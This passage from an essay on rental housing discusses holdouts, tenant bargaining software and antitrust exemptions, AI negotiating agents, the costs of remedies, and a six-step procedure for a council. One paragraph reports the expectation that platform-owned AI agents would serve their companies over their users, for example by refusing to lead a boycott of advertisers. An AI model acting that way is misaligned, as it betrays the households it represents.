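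Holdouts are another problem. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could form a club. Each would privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and the software would make one offer at a common price. He thinks nobody would gain by exaggerating, because it couldn't increase anyone's share. But if the deal needs unanimous consent, the owner with the highest minimum can raise the price by exaggerating. Suppose three owners would accept €1,000, €2,000 and €5,000. The common price has to be at least €5,000 each. If the third owner enters €8,000 and the developer can afford €24,000, all three get €8,000. Krier would charge people who repeatedly ask too much, but then somebody has to judge what is too much.

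Software that lets 980 households commit to a joint refusal in a second would let 49 landlords commit to a joint demand just as quickly, and the landlords are fewer and richer. The law already treats some groups differently for this reason. Since the Clayton Act of 1914, American antitrust law has exempted some trade union activity. A council that wants tenants to bargain together could seek a similar exemption for tenants but not landlords. To stop a tenants' group from becoming a cartel, the exemption could require it to admit any tenant, let members leave and publish what it agrees.

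Another rule for agents, a strict ban on threats, could stop tenants from organising while doing nothing about the leases. The tenants' agents would have to say something like "drop the condition, or 980 flats will stay empty", which is a threat compared with last year, when every flat was full. An exception for joint refusals to deal would solve this, though landlords would want it too.

Whoever controls the tenants' agents could also undermine the tenants. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect the first successful agents to belong to large platform companies and serve those companies' interests. A household's agent might come from the website where landlords advertise, and that website would have little reason to let the agent lead a boycott of its advertisers. The paper recommends agents that act only for their users and run on hardware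 or private cloud space that the users control. It also points out that people find it harder to change agents once an agent has spent years learning about them, so a household could have trouble leaving its agent as well as its landlord.

Finally, agents can make it harder to get an answer to an application by making it easier to apply. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) reports that many firms already receive several times more job applications than before, because applying has become easier. If 1,000 households' agents each apply to all 50 landlords, the landlords get 50,000 applications. They will probably sort these with software, and similar software may turn away the same people everywhere. A joint negotiation avoids some of this by replacing thousands of separate enquiries with one.

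### Every remedy takes something away

A landlord could object that these remedies only move the restriction to somebody else. A ban takes away his option to let on the terms he prefers. It also takes away a tenant's option to give up privacy for a lower rent, which some tenants would choose. Guaranteed rooms cost taxpayers money, and a joint refusal leaves landlords with empty flats.

All of this is true, but it is a reason to compare the losses, which aren't equal. We can compare them using Zwolinski's factors: how important the lost option is, what alternatives remain, and how directly someone ends up under another's control. A landlord who can no longer impose the condition can still choose his tenants, set the rent and collect a deposit. A tenant who has to accept it loses the privacy of her messages and has almost nowhere else to go. Nozick would reply that the landlord's loss counts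 for more because he owns the flat. That reply depends on the argument about rights, and it would count against tax-funded rooms as much as against a ban.

The objection is much stronger when a rule is broader than the problem. New York's provision would stop a small landlord from using software that analyses public rents, even if he only wanted to know whether he was charging too much. That restriction might be justified if the software raises rents throughout a city, but it would be hard to justify if few landlords used it and tenants could easily rent elsewhere.

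Sometimes a rule can add an option without removing one. The council could require every landlord to offer two leases for each flat, one with the condition and one without, and cap the difference in rent at the €30 a month the records save. Tenants who don't mind the condition would keep their discount, and others could pay more to avoid it. A tenant with only €20 a month to spare couldn't afford the second lease, though, so the council might have to pay the difference.

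This compromise can also fail. The tenants with the tidiest records have the most to gain from showing them, so they take the discount first. Landlords then suspect those who don't, and prefer applicants who accept the condition. People with average records hand them over to avoid suspicion, and eventually refusing looks like admitting to a bad record. If landlords can see which lease applicants want before choosing a tenant, the second lease may protect hardly anyone. The council could require landlords to choose the tenant first. If they get around that rule, a complete ban may restrict people less than a choice they can't safely make.

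### A procedure for the council

The following steps would suit the rental town and, with small changes, other markets where people can't avoid a shared condition.

1. **Define the condition and the group.** Write down exactly what people have to accept and who must accept it. "Renting" is too broad, and "renting from Mr Smith" is too narrow.
2. **Count the usable exits.** Include only those that someone with little money could use in time, and state the period. Record the exit ratio, how many people are looking for an exit, and what happens to those who don't find one.
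3. **Find the cause.** If there are too few homes, a ban on one term will probably lead landlords to demand something else, so the council needs to add homes as well. If there are spare homes but every lease has the same term, it can ban the term or require an alternative. If landlords share data or software, it can restrict that. If sellers avoid undercutting one another, it can audit their prices.
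4. **Protect people in the meantime.** New flats and lawsuits take years. A guaranteed room or a cash payment can help this winter.
5. **Compare what people would lose.** Ask landlords, taxpayers and tenants who like the condition what the rule would cost them. If two rules would create the same exits, choose the one that costs them less.
6. **Measure again after a year.** Use the same definitions as before, and compare the town with a similar one that didn't change its rules. Check rents, deposits, empty flats and how many people every landlord has refused, as well as the exit ratio. Look separately at people on low incomes and at groups that landlords may be guessing about. If the ratio has risen but these people still can't get a flat, find out what stops them and change the rule.
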